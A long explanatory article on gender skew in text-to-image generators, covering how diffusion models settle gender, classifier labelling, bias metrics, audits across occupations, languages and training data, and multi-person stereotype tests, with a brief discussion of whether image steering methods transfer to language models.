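# Gender bias in text-to-image generation, and whether steering methods for images transfer to language models

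## How image generators picture people, and how gender skew is measured

A text-to-image model, such as Stable Diffusion, FLUX or the image generators in ChatGPT and Gemini, produces a picture from a written description called a prompt. The prompt leaves most details open, and the model fills them in. "A photo of a nurse", for example, specifies an occupation but not the nurse's age, hair, surroundings or gender. Over many pictures, the model tends to fill in gender along stereotyped lines. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (Sambandham and Schön, 2026) gives two standard examples: "a carpenter" yields mostly men, and "a nurse" yields mostly women.

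### From prompt to picture

Most of the models in this research are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in small steps until a picture remains. FLUX.1-Dev, from Black Forest Labs, is a convenient example because much of the recent steering work uses it.

The prompt first goes to a text encoder, a network that turns words into vectors (lists of numbers). FLUX has two text encoders, CLIP and T5. CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions, turns the prompt into a single vector of 768 numbers that influences the picture as a whole. T5 produces a sequence of vectors that represents the wording in more detail.

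Next the program fills a grid with random numbers. A much larger network takes in this noise together with the text vectors and outputs a direction in which to change the grid. The program moves a short way in that direction, runs the network again on the result, and so on. In symbols:

x(t − Δt) = x(t) − Δt · v(x(t), t, c)

Here x is the unfinished picture, c the text vectors, v the network's output and Δt the size of the step. Time runs backwards, from t = 1 (pure noise) to t = 0 (the clean image). Sambandham and Schön took 21 steps per picture on FLUX. Older versions of Stable Diffusion also turn noise into an image in steps, but with different arithmetic. The network estimates the noise in the current image and the program subtracts it. Li, Shen and colleagues (2023) describe this method in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*.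 The same prompt gives a different nurse if the program starts from different random numbers.

Some newer generators instead use a language model to produce an image token by token, much as the same model writes a sentence one word or part of a word at a time.

### Where gender gets settled

Even when a prompt names no gender, its text vectors are closer to one gender before image generation begins. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) took captions in sets of three that differed only in the gender word (neutral, masculine or feminine) and ran them through three Stable Diffusion models. In every space it examined, from the encoded prompt to the finished image, the neutral version was closer to the masculine version than to the feminine one. This is a tendency across ordinary captions, and a word like "nurse" can bring the neutral version closer to the feminine one instead.

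But the text vectors are identical for every picture from one prompt, so they can only make a gender more or less likely. The random numbers are why one nurse comes out a woman and the next a man, and their effect on gender seems to be fixed fairly early in the denoising.

At each step of image generation, *OASIS Uncovers* (Dehdashtian, Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) computed how the network's output would differ if the prompt described a man instead of a woman, and measured how far the actual step pointed along that difference. In one picture of "an Iranian person", age and beard took shape within the first three steps and gender at about the seventh. These attributes hardly changed after step 20.

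Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, took finished pictures, added noise for a time t, and then denoised them again. The model restores the same person if only a little noise was added, but in effect starts over if there was a lot. For portraits of a "laboratory technician" from Stable Diffusion 2.1, the new picture showed a person of the same gender more than 80% of the time at t = 80 but only about half the time at t = 84. So gender depended on a very short stretch of the process, on their time scale.

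A simple mathematical model shows how such a sudden change can happen. In it, the pictures of men and the pictures of women form two round clouds of points, with their centres a distance D apart and a scatter of about 1 around each centre. Adding noise for a time t shrinks the distance to D·e^(−t), while the scatter stays the same. The clouds merge when the distance has shrunk to about 1, near t = ln D. Denoising runs this process in reverse, so both genders remain possible until it reaches that point, and soon afterwards only one does. *Blink of an eye* (2025) works this case out exactly and shows that the window in which gender is decided does not widen as the number of dimensions grows. It also derives narrow windows for token-by-token generation, which matters for language models. Real pictures of nurses do not form two round clouds, so the theory makes a narrow window plausible but does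 not predict where it falls.

Intervening at different steps gives a more direct test. In pictures of two or three people, Sambandham and Schön pushed each person toward a randomly chosen gender for six of the 21 steps. The pictured gender matched the target in 76% of cases when the push began at step 4 and in 65% when it began at step 6. With random targets, no push would give about 50%. For gender, the starting step seems to be what matters, since a push from step 6 did equally well whether it lasted four steps or eight. Sambandham and Schön instead attribute the weaker result to the shorter time left for steering, which does not fit their gender figures well.

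### Steering, and what transfer would mean

Pushing a model in this way, by altering its internal vectors while it runs and leaving its training alone, is called steering. The simplest version is one line of arithmetic:

new vector = old vector + α × steering vector

The steering vector is a direction such as "toward male", which researchers obtain by comparing the model's vectors with and without that attribute, and α is the steering strength. *Embedding Arithmetic* (Sambandham and Schön, 2026) steers the CLIP encoding of the prompt. The method adds α times the male direction to the 768 numbers for "a photo of a nurse", then runs the denoising as usual. At α = 0 the picture stays the same. A moderate α changes the person's gender, and a very large α produces a picture that no longer shows nursing.

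Using the same vector for every picture would replace one skew with another, since every nurse would become a man. To get a mixture, Li and colleagues pick the male or the female vector at random for each picture, with equal probability. They add the vector to the middle layer of the denoising network at every step, rather than to the encoded prompt. Both procedures count as steering in latent space, the space of a model's internal vectors, but a model has many such spaces, and a result for one may not hold for another.

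Language models also have internal vectors, so one can apply the same arithmetic to them. A steering method transfers if the procedure developed for images also reduces gender bias in text, for instance in whether a model writes "he" or "she" for a nurse. The procedure has to be rerun on the language model, because a direction among CLIP's 768 numbers has no meaning in a model with different vectors and training. Steering an image generator's text encoder does not count as transfer, because the output is still an image.

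The idea came to image generation from work on text. Sambandham and Schön trace it to Bolukbasi and colleagues, who in 2016 represented gender stereotypes by the difference between the word vectors for "he" and "she". Each word had one fixed vector in that work, but a modern language model recomputes its vectors with every token it writes. The 2016 success therefore settles little about whether steering methods for images transfer to language models.

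### Labelling perceived gender

A person in a generated image has no gender identity to ask about, so researchers record perceived gender, which a rater or program assigns based on appearance. *Survey of Bias In Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Subramonian and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 papers and found that they used gender in this sense throughout, usually with only two categories.

Some teams have people label the images, but most now use software because a study may involve thousands of pictures. FairFace is a classifier trained on photographs chosen to be balanced by race, gender and age. DeepFace is an open-source package for analysing faces. Researchers can also use CLIP to check whether a picture is a closer match for the phrase "a man" or "a woman", or they can ask a model that answers questions about pictures, "What is the gender of the person in the image?" *A Large Scale Analysis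 of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) used this last method with InternVL2-8B, whose answers agreed with human labels on 228 of 229 images that each showed one person.

The most careful check of gender classifiers on generated faces is by Sambandham and Schön. They asked two generators for groups such as "three Black women" and kept the pictures that showed the right number of faces, which gave them 1,832 faces whose gender was stated in the prompt. FairFace labelled 99.7% of them correctly, CLIP 99.9% and DeepFace 92.7%. Agreement among the three was 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The test is somewhat easy, since a prompt that asks for women probably yields faces that look more plainly female than a prompt that leaves gender open. CLIP's score is weaker evidence than the other two, because a CLIP encoder also helped to produce the pictures.

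DeepFace matters most here because several of the large counts rely on it. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) had one person check 50 of DeepFace's labels, and 48 were correct. With a sample that small, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 13%. They also ran DeepFace in a mode that returns a gender even when it finds no face.

How much such errors distort the measured skew depends on their direction. If DeepFace mislabels 7.3% of men and 7.3% of women, a set with 80 men and 20 women would be counted as about 76 to 24, and the study would understate the skew a little. If every error instead turns a woman into a man, with the same overall accuracy on a balanced set, an evenly divided set would be counted as 57 men to 43 women, and the study would report a skew that does not exist. Because the accuracy is the same in both cases, it can't be used to determine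 which kind of error occurred. A finding of 95% men would indicate a real skew in either case, but a finding of 56% men could result from the second kind of error alone.

Gender is harder to label in pictures of several people. Wan and colleagues report that BLIP-2, an earlier question-answering model, does not do this reliably. FairFace and DeepFace work on single faces, so a separate program has to find and crop each face first.

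Using only two categories also leaves people out. Only six of the 36 papers in the survey looked beyond men and women. The classifier gives androgynous and non-binary people one of the two labels, so a count can look even while such people are absent or mislabelled. *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models* (2023) instead compares how often items such as boots appear in pictures from prompts about women and from otherwise identical prompts about men, and averages the differences. This method shows how clothing differs between a model's pictures of men and women without labelling the person, but it cannot measure how many of the nurses pictured are women.

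### An even split or the workforce

Researchers measure gender skew by comparing the share of women in generated images with a reference, mostly either an even split between men and women or the actual share of women in the occupation. The choice of reference can determine whether women appear overrepresented or underrepresented. In Gupta and Brown's data, 65 of 100 nurses generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5 were women. That is 15 percentage points above an even split but 22 points below the actual share of women among registered nurses in the US, which is 87% according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

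The case for the even split is partly practical. Sambandham and Schön adopt it in *Embedding Arithmetic* because deciding on a proper distribution for each profession is subjective and difficult. An even split works for any prompt and needs no statistics. But it still reflects a view about how pictures ought to look, and it would count images that matched the actual gender ratio in nursing as badly biased. *FairGen* (2024) makes the choice explicit by letting the user set any target distribution, though the typical one is uniform.

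Dehdashtian and colleagues argue for measuring bias against real-world figures. They point out that under the even-split standard, an unbiased model would have to show half of all Iranians wearing turbans, when 0.2% of Iranians wear one. The example is more convincing for clothing than for gender, since about half of all people are women. For gender, the dispute is whether to compare the share of women among pictured nurses with their share among people in general or among real nurses.

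They also count a departure as a stereotype only if it runs in the stereotyped direction. They would call a model that drew mostly female doctors biased but not stereotyping. In their results, the expected stereotype for "an Indian person" was male, so FLUX.1 scored zero even though it drew men in only 31.6% of its pictures, against a real share of 51%.

Workforce figures describe one country in one year, and a model that matched them exactly would also reproduce whatever barriers had shaped them. Researchers also have to match the word in the prompt to a statistical category. Gupta and Brown acknowledge that "cleaner" could mean janitors, 29% of whom are women in the US figures, or maids and housekeepers, 89% of whom are. They used a weighted average of 46%. The four models they tested drew women in 8% to 20% of pictures of cleaners, which is 9 to 21 points too few by the first category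 and 69 to 81 by the second. Women are underrepresented either way, but the size of the gap depends on the category. "Scientist" covers both physicists (about 20% women) and psychologists (about 75%). "Babysitter" has no category, so researchers have to use the figure for childcare workers. For some attributes, there is almost no data. Dehdashtian and colleagues put the real share of Mexicans who wear a sombrero at 50%, which looks like a placeholder.

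### Entropy and the deviation ratio

Two summary numbers recur in the studies, and both take the even split as their reference.

Shannon entropy measures how evenly a set divides among categories. With p₁ the share of men and p₂ the share of women,

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂)

Entropy is 1 for an even split and 0 for a set of one gender. For a set of 80 men and 20 women, the men contribute 0.8 × 0.322 = 0.258 and the women contribute 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.464, so the entropy is about 0.72.

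The deviation ratio measures the distance from an even split as a fraction of the largest distance possible. Li and colleagues give it in a form that works for any number of categories:

Δ = max |N_c/N − 1/C| / (1 − 1/C)

N is the number of pictures, N_c the number in category c, and C the number of categories. The maximum runs over the categories. For 80 men and 20 women, the deviation ratio is (0.8 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.6. With two genders, it equals the difference between their shares, here 80% minus 20%. A more balanced set of pictures has a lower deviation ratio but higher entropy.

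| Men : women | Entropy | Deviation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50 : 50 | 1.00 | 0.0 |
| 60 : 40 | 0.97 | 0.2 |
| 80 : 20 | 0.72 | 0.6 |
| 95 : 5 | 0.29 | 0.9 |
| 100 : 0 | 0.00 | 1.0 |

Entropy changes little when the split between men and women is close to even. A set with 60% men and 40% women still scores 0.97, so a method can achieve near-perfect entropy and leave a visible imbalance. The deviation ratio rises in proportion to the imbalance, but it overstates skew in small samples because it counts chance departures in either direction. A generator equally likely to picture a man or a woman would score about 0.25 on average over sets of ten pictures. With the 150 pictures that Li and colleagues generated for each profession, the average would still be about 0.065, so differences between methods below that level mean little.

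Neither entropy nor the deviation ratio shows which gender is in the majority, and both can understate skew when researchers pool images from different occupations or generators. A hundred male carpenters and a hundred female nurses together give an entropy of 1 and a deviation ratio of 0. Pooling has a similar effect in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestrio, 2026), which tested two commercial generators with prompts such as "a person, photorealistic". DeepFace labelled 93.7% of the people from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as women and 70.6% of those from GPT Image 1.5 as men, giving deviation ratios of 0.87 and 0.41. Pooling the images lowers the ratio to 0.23.

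The same can happen when one picture shows several people. An even total may come from a mix of all-male and all-female scenes, or from scenes that always show a male boss with a female assistant. Researchers therefore also measure within-image diversity, which is how varied the people in one picture are, and a stereotype score, which compares the share of people drawn in the stereotyped gender for their role with the share drawn in the other gender.

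## Counts of gender in pictures of one person

In most audits of image generators, researchers write prompts that name a job but no gender, generate many pictures from each, and count the men and women. In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni and colleagues did this for about 150 occupations with Stable Diffusion and other generators, and found that men and white people dominated the pictures. Naik and Nushi reported similar stereotypes the same year. Later audits cover more generators, more languages and subjects other than work. They consistently find that pictures of manual and technical jobs show mostly men, but their results differ for jobs that mostly women do, in one case even for the same generator.

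### Twenty occupations and four versions of Stable Diffusion

Gupta and Brown tested whether newer models are less skewed. They chose ten jobs historically held mostly by men, such as pilot and surgeon, and ten "female-coded" jobs historically held mostly by women, such as nurse and librarian. For each job they wrote five prompts, including "a photo of a surgeon" and "a headshot of a surgeon", and generated 20 pictures per prompt with each of four Stable Diffusion models. This gave 8,000 pictures, or 100 per job per model. DeepFace labelled the person as a man in 76.4% of the 8,000 pictures.

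| Model | Men, all jobs | Shortfall of women, all jobs | Shortfall of women, female-coded jobs | Average distance from an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 27.1 | 41.1 | 28.9 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 27.6 | 39.8 | 31.5 |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 31.2 | 45.9 | 32.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 20.4 | 26.0 | 29.1 |

The shortfall is women's share of the occupation in the US minus their share in the pictures. Both the shortfall and the distance from an even split are in percentage points.

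Even in the ten female-coded jobs, 57.6% of the pictures showed men, which implies about 95% in the other ten. SDXL drew women in 31% of its pictures of hair stylists, though 92% of US hair stylists are women. Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew women in 17% of its pictures of teachers, compared with 74% in the workforce. The shares of women in these twenty US occupations average almost exactly 50%, so comparing the total with the workforce gives nearly the same result as comparing it with an even split.

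Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the newest model, produces the fewest men but is no closer to an even split, job by job, than Stable Diffusion 1.5. This is because nearly all of the drop from SDXL is in the female-coded jobs, where the share of men fell from 65.5% to 45.2%. In the male-coded jobs it fell only from about 96.5% to 95%, and among pilots it rose to 98%, from 80–88% in earlier versions.

Gupta and Brown also conclude that newer models are more sensitive to phrasing. Across the five phrasings of a prompt, the share of men had an average standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.3 points in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But each phrasing had only 20 pictures per model, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 11 points for a job that a model splits evenly between men and women, and about 5 points for a job with 95% men. Stable Diffusion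 3 Medium has more jobs near an even split, so its average standard deviation would be higher even if phrasing had no effect.

Gupta and Brown also tested OpenAI's GPT-image-1 on five jobs, with one phrasing and 20 pictures per job. It drew men in 80% of pictures of programmers, 100% of construction workers, 70% of firefighters, 65% of cleaners and 35% of nurses. These average 70% (the paper's text gives 68.5%), compared with 84.5% for the Stable Diffusion models on the same jobs. Gupta and Brown call the difference small because Cramér's V, a measure of association, is only 0.08. But Cramér's V shrinks when one group is much smaller than the other, and they compared 100 pictures with 2,000. A gap of about 15 points would matter if it were real, but it may not be, because the margin of error is around 20 points for most of the individual jobs.

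The study's main weakness is the age of its models. Stable Diffusion 3 Medium dates from 2024, and the paper appeared in September 2026. Gupta and Brown lacked the hardware to run later versions. The only check on the labels was one author's review of 50 pictures, and the reference figures for "cleaner" and "scientist" depend on which US job category one picks. Correcting these last two problems could not reduce the 97% male share for programmers to an even split, but both matter for jobs in the middle of the range.

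### Other audits of occupations

Other teams have found less skew. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) tested five generators on 151 occupations in English and German, with FairFace as the classifier. Midjourney v6.1, Playground v2.5 and Stable Diffusion 3 Medium produced more than 55% men, DALL-E 3 was even, and FLUX.1-dev drew more women than men. Those totals include pictures of groups and, apparently, pictures from German prompts with explicitly feminine job titles. But for English prompts that only named a job, DALL-E 3 and FLUX.1-dev were close to even, while Playground drew about 70% men.

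Some of the difference from Gupta and Brown probably comes from the list of jobs. In the English prompts, women made up 72% of the faces in healthcare and social services but 14% in construction and maintenance, so a list with more construction jobs would yield more men overall, even with the same generator.

Klassert and colleagues also found no sign that the models exaggerate the gender gaps in German employment figures, although the researchers had to match their occupations to broad sectors. For technical jobs, every model except Playground drew a smaller share of men than the matching sectors employ.

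Their result for DALL-E 3 is more favourable than they suggest. For each prompt, they measured how far the share of men was from one half, then averaged these distances over all prompts. DALL-E 3 scored 0.195, the lowest of the five but well above their baseline for a model with only random variation. That baseline is too strict for four pictures per prompt. A generator that chose each person's gender by coin toss would score about 0.19 on four pictures of one person, and somewhat less on groups, where there are more faces to count. Chance could therefore explain nearly all of DALL-E 3's score.

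*The Digital Mirror* (2025) reports the opposite for the same generator. In occupations where women hold over 90% of the jobs in Finland, DALL-E 3 drew women in only 46.8% of the pictures. In gender-balanced occupations, it drew them in 3.2%. Ideogram, another commercial generator, drew women in 52.6% of the pictures overall, and its share of women was close to that of the Finnish workforce in every group of occupations. The two studies used different prompts, and OpenAI can change a commercial service at any time, so the teams may not have tested exactly the same system. Figures for DALL-E 3 are therefore hard to interpret without the date and the prompts.

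### Activities, places and objects

Occupations are only a small part of what people ask image generators to draw. The largest count, *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* by Girrbach and colleagues, used 3,217 prompts covering 1,405 everyday activities described by US crowd workers, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. Each prompt was written with five different openings, such as "a person", "someone" and "a colleague". Five models (two versions of FLUX and three of Stable Diffusion 3 and 3.5) each generated 40 pictures per opening, about 3.2 million in total.

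The team kept 2,293,295 of the pictures, discarding those with no person, with nobody whose gender was clear, or with both a man and a woman. A picture of a female doctor with a male patient is therefore excluded, so the results don't show any tendency of a model to draw one gender mainly in pictures that include both.

The shares of women below are averages over the five models for groups of similar prompts.

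| Kind of prompt | More often women | More often men |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | Baby care 88%, crafts 85%, shopping 83% | Football 2%, car maintenance 8%, gaming 9% |
| Places | Schools 68%, childcare 60% | Car-related places 7%, shipping 10% |
| Objects | Underwear and swimwear 83%, jewellery 77% | Metal objects 21%, vehicles 26% |
| Occupations | Nursing 96%, veterinary jobs 90% | Construction 1%, installers 0% |

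Housework follows the same pattern. Women appear in 68% of the pictures of laundry and 66% of those of washing dishes, but in only 5% of those of outdoor work on the house. They appear in 24% of the pictures of activities to do with money, such as worrying about it. However, the prompts for some of the most male-dominated activities, which involved a parent and a son, were not neutral because they contained the word "son".

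Occupations gave the most extreme results, with most prompts producing almost only one gender, usually men. Most object prompts produced a mixture, with the distribution peaking near 40% women, and nearly all place prompts leaned male. An audit limited to jobs will therefore overstate how often a generator draws only one gender, but the lean toward men also appears outside jobs. The prompts ranked in much the same order across all five models, and the larger models were not noticeably less skewed.

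Girrbach and colleagues could compare the pictures with US workforce figures for 365 of the occupations. Depending on the model, the pictures exaggerated the male majority in 79% to 88% of the occupations where most workers are men, and the female majority in 41% to 63% of those where most are women. Gupta and Brown instead found mostly men even in pictures of jobs held mostly by women.

The results conflict most for nurses. Gupta and Brown counted 42% men among the nurses drawn by Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Girrbach and colleagues found an average of 96% women for nursing jobs across five models, including this one, so it must have drawn at least 80% women in their test. The two studies used different prompts and classifiers, and Girrbach and colleagues dropped pictures of nurses with patients of the other gender. DeepFace may have labelled some female nurses as men, although the hand check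 of 50 pictures found only two errors of any kind. Until someone runs both classifiers on the same pictures, the claim that models draw men in women's jobs will be much less certain than the claim that they draw men in men's jobs.

### How details in the prompt change the count

Most of these prompts are very short, but people often add a setting or a mood, and it is not obvious whether that weakens or strengthens a stereotype.

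*ContextBias* (Kolli, Emami and colleagues, 2026) varied the setting in prompts for 92 jobs. The prompts gave no setting, placed the person at work, or described them doing something unrelated in an unrelated place. Four models, including FLUX.1 and Alibaba's Qwen-Image, produced 66,240 pictures. The scenery and framing changed with the prompt, but clothes, tools and demographic cues mostly stayed the same. SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image drew every dancer as a woman in all three conditions.

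FLUX.1's score of only 19.7 out of 100 for female dancers may not be a real exception. The score is the percentage of pictures with the feature divided by one plus the spread between conditions, in percentage points. A model that drew 98% women with a spread of four points would score 19.6. Small differences between conditions lower the score so much that a low score is a poor indication of how common the stereotype is.

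Moods and descriptions have a larger effect. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, built a program that looks for wordings which shift gender without naming it. A language model writes a prompt one token at a time, with instructions to keep it neutral. At each step the program holds several unfinished prompts and tries them on the image generator. A small classifier reads the generator's internal vectors and estimates how likely the picture is to show a man. Each candidate then gets a score:

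score = log P(prompt) + λ · log P(man | prompt)

The language model assigns a high P(prompt) to natural text. P(man | prompt) is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a picture shows a man, averaged over several pictures, and λ sets the weight of that estimate. The program keeps the best candidates, extends each by another token and repeats. To search for prompts that yield women, it uses P(woman | prompt) instead.

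On Stable Diffusion 1.5, 69% of images showed men when the language model wrote prompts without this guidance. With λ at 100, the search raised that to 91%. A search in the other direction raised the share of women from 27% to 66%. "Artist" alone produced men in 58% of images. Adding "focusing intently" raised that to 79%, while adding "ethereally beautiful" produced women in 84%.

The search also worked on two versions of the model that other researchers had altered to reduce bias. One produced 49% men on a standard list of occupations and 76% on the prompts from the search. The other produced 31% and 67%. A good score on a standard list is therefore weak evidence that a correction will hold for other prompts.

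The method requires gender-neutral prompts, but some were not neutral. Plitsis and colleagues used a language model to help remove prompts that revealed gender, yet one of their published examples describes a doctor committed to "her patient's well-being", and another puts an engineer in a red dress. The results are also worst cases by design, so they show how far wording can move the count, but not how often an ordinary user would write such a prompt.

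### Prompts in other languages

An English prompt for a "doctor" leaves gender open. A German prompt must use either "Doktor", which is masculine but also the general term, or "Doktorin", which is feminine. If image generators interpret the masculine general term as male, German users should see more men.

*Multilingual Text-to-Image Generation Magnifies Gender Stereotypes* (Friedrich, Hämmerl and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 150 occupations and 20 adjectives in nine languages. Native speakers corrected the translations. Arabic, French, German, Italian and Spanish have masculine and feminine job titles. English and Japanese mark gender only in pronouns, and Chinese and Korean have no grammatical gender. Five multilingual models made 100 portraits for each prompt, over 1.8 million in all, and the FairFace classifier labelled the gender of the person in each.

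Every model showed a gender skew well beyond chance in its supported languages, but the size of the skew did not track grammatical gender. The MultiFusion model was far more skewed in Spanish than in French, although both languages use the masculine as the general term. Results were also skewed in Chinese and Korean, which lack grammatical gender. So a masculine job title cannot be the main cause, though it seems to matter in particular cases. For one prompt, the English word "lawyer" produced an image of a woman, while the masculine translations produced a man. Klassert and colleagues found a similar effect on a larger scale, with Playground drawing about 70% men for English job titles and over 80% for masculine German ones.

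Friedrich and colleagues also tested prompts that described a job without naming it, such as "a person who manages finances for others as a profession" instead of "an accountant". These prompts reduced the gender skew on average but did not remove it. The models also needed roughly 10% more attempts to produce 100 recognisable faces, and they often generated a wider scene of the activity instead of a portrait.

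German writers who want to include everyone sometimes put a star inside a word, as in "Jurist\*in" for a lawyer of any gender. The star reduced the skew slightly, but seemingly not because the models treat the word as neutral. The text encoder splits it into the masculine stem, the star and the feminine ending, and the ending appears to have most of the effect. In the examples, the star could turn a man into a woman but usually not the reverse, so it does not help with jobs that the models already depict as female. Explicitly feminine titles produced almost only images of women, even for firefighters, so the models can evidently draw women in these jobs but do not do so by default.

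### Whether the training pictures explain the skew

An obvious possible cause of the gender skew is the training data, since a model that learned from pictures of mostly male engineers should draw mostly male engineers. Several researchers had also reported "bias amplification", in which the generated pictures are more skewed than the training pictures. This is puzzling because training rewards a model for matching its data.

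Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, looked into this with Stable Diffusion 1.4, whose training pictures and captions come from LAION, a public collection. For each of 62 occupations they took 500 training pictures whose captions contained the job title, and generated 500 pictures from each of four short prompts. With G the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, amplification is

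A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

If 25% of the training pictures of engineers show women but only 10% of the generated ones do, A is 40 − 25 = 15 points. Over all the occupations and prompts the average was 12.57 points. (They left out jobs whose skew changed direction, for which the formula makes little sense.)

The prompts left out gender, but about 60% of the training captions stated it. People tend to state gender when it is unexpected, and the captions did so for 68% of female mechanics but only 30% of male ones. Many of the training pictures of women therefore have captions such as "young female mechanic", while a prompt for "a mechanic" resembles the captions that leave gender out, whose pictures show mostly men.

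To test this explanation, Seshadri and colleagues compared like with like in stages:

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions with the job title | 12.57 |
| Only captions that do not state gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions worded like the prompts that do not state gender | 4.35 |
| The training captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

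The last figure is small partly because some captions include a word like "female", which determines the gender the model draws. For captions without a stated gender, the amplification was still small, at 2.05 points. So most of the apparent amplification came from comparing different kinds of text, and the model largely reproduced the gender balance of the pictures that matched its prompt.

Some of the amplification remains unexplained. After the closest matching of captions, it was only 1.11 points for "a photo of the face of" but 8.72 for "a portrait photo of". Seshadri and colleagues could not separate the effect of LAION from that of CLIP, the text encoder, because CLIP's training data is not public. The study covers two closely related early models, so its figures may not hold for FLUX.

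The pictures are still skewed, since a user who types "an engineer" gets 10% women in the example above. But the finding suggests a different remedy. Adding pictures of female engineers to the training data may do little if every caption says "female engineer". Captions that just say "engineer" would connect those pictures to the prompts people write.

Pictures on the web also differ from the workforce. Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, collected the top 100 Google Images results for thousands of jobs and social roles in August 2020 and had people label the faces. For 685 occupations, the average share of men was about 57.5% in the pictures and 54% in US census data. This 3.5-point gap is much smaller than the 20 to 31 points that Gupta and Brown found between generated pictures and the workforce. The two studies used different lists of jobs,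 so one gap cannot simply be subtracted from the other. But the comparison suggests that a general excess of men online would not by itself explain the gap in generated pictures, and it fits the idea that this gap depends on which pictures have captions without a stated gender.

### Whether skewed pictures change beliefs

Guilbeault and colleagues then tested whether pictures affect what people believe about jobs. They recruited 450 Americans, of whom 423 finished. One group searched Google Images for 22 occupations, another searched Google News for text about them, and a control group searched for unrelated things such as apples and guitars. Participants uploaded a description of each thing they searched for. After each search, they rated which gender they associated with an occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

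People who had searched for pictures gave stronger ratings, in either direction, than people who had searched for text, by 0.06 on average. This average difference is small, but it was much larger for "model", which had an average rating of −0.32 after text searches and −0.62 after picture searches. The text group did not differ from the control group.

One reason for the difference is that people can be described in text without mentioning their gender, but a picture of a person usually shows it. When the researchers compared only uploads that indicated a gender, pictures were still linked to stronger ratings (0.41 against 0.35). This second comparison is weaker evidence, because participants chose what to upload and those with stronger associations may have picked different material.

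The participants also took a timed sorting test that measured how strongly they linked men with science and women with the liberal arts. The picture group showed a stronger link than the control group, and still did three days later. The difference between the picture and text groups was not statistically significant. Guilbeault and colleagues treat the timed test as suggestive and put more weight on the ratings.

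The experiment gives a reason to expect generated pictures to influence beliefs, but it tested only pictures from a search engine. Generated pictures are often more lopsided in gender, which could make the effect larger. But someone who asks for a picture of a nurse knows that a machine made it up, and may not take it as evidence about nurses.

### What an even count can hide

With enough pictures per job, counting can show whether a generator draws nearly all programmers as men and whether the next version does the same. An even split across all jobs is harder to interpret, because male-dominated and female-dominated jobs can cancel out. This happened with the unaltered Stable Diffusion 1.5, which produced 53% men on the standard list of occupations that Plitsis and colleagues used. A version retrained to reduce bias produced 49%, so distinguishing the two models requires counts for each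 job.

A model can also produce an even gender split because it does not understand the prompt. When Friedrich and colleagues prompted a model in languages it had not been specifically trained on, the gender balance was close to 50/50, but the pictures often had nothing to do with the job. The model sometimes took thousands of attempts to produce 100 faces. A gender count is therefore informative only if the pictures are also checked against the prompt.

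None of these audits weights its prompts by how often people use them, so the percentages do not estimate what a typical user sees.

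## Tests with two or more people in the picture

Suppose someone asks an image generator four times for a picture of a CEO and an assistant. Two of the pictures show two men, and the other two show two women. The aggregate balance is perfect, with four men and four women, but within-image diversity is zero because no picture contains both a man and a woman. If every picture shows one man and one woman, both measures are perfect, even if the man is the CEO all four times.

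The stereotype score is the percentage of people whose pictured gender fits the stereotype for their role, minus the percentage whose gender goes against it. For a picture of a CEO and an assistant, the stereotype is that the CEO is male and the assistant is female.

| Four pictures of a CEO and an assistant | Men : women | Pictures with both genders | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two men in two pictures, two women in the other two | 4 : 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 |
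| Male CEO and female assistant in all four | 4 : 4 | 4 of 4 | 100 |
| Male CEO in two pictures, female CEO in the other two, always with an assistant of the other gender | 4 : 4 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| Two men in all four | 8 : 0 | 0 of 4 | 0 |

The last row shows why the stereotype score is not enough by itself. A set of eight men and no women scores zero, because the four male CEOs fit the stereotype and the four male assistants go against it. Scoring the roles separately gives 100 for the CEOs and −100 for the assistants, which shows that everyone in both roles is a man.

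For larger groups, one can measure within-image diversity by averaging the entropy of each picture's gender split. A group of three cannot split evenly between two genders, so its entropy is at most 0.92 bits.

Audits of one-person pictures provide none of this information. Measuring who gets which role takes prompts written for the purpose.

### The Paired Stereotype Test

In *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2025) built a test in which each prompt asks for two people with different jobs, for example "one sheriff on the left and one nurse on the right". Raters can tell from the positions which person is supposed to be the sheriff.

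The jobs come from two lists that earlier researchers based on US labour statistics. Twenty are stereotypically male, including carpenter, sheriff, lawyer and CEO, and twenty are stereotypically female, including nurse, librarian, accountant and assistant. Pairing every job on one list with every job on the other gives 400 pairs. Wan and Chang used each pair in both orders so that a tendency to put men on the left, for example, would not look like a stereotype about jobs. This produced 800 pictures, with each job appearing in 40.

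Another set of prompts pairs two people in the same occupation but of different rank, such as an accountant manager next to an assistant. The high-ranking roles are manager, supervisor, leader and CEO, which Wan and Chang treat as stereotypically male. The low-ranking roles are assistant, employee, worker and intern. They combined these roles with 36 occupations, leaving out the four jobs that already imply a rank, which gives 1,152 possible prompts. To save computation, they ran three rounds, each time picking one high and one low role per occupation and generating a picture for each order of the two roles, for 216 pictures in total.

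For comparison, they also generated pictures of one person at a time, three for each job or combination of occupation and rank.

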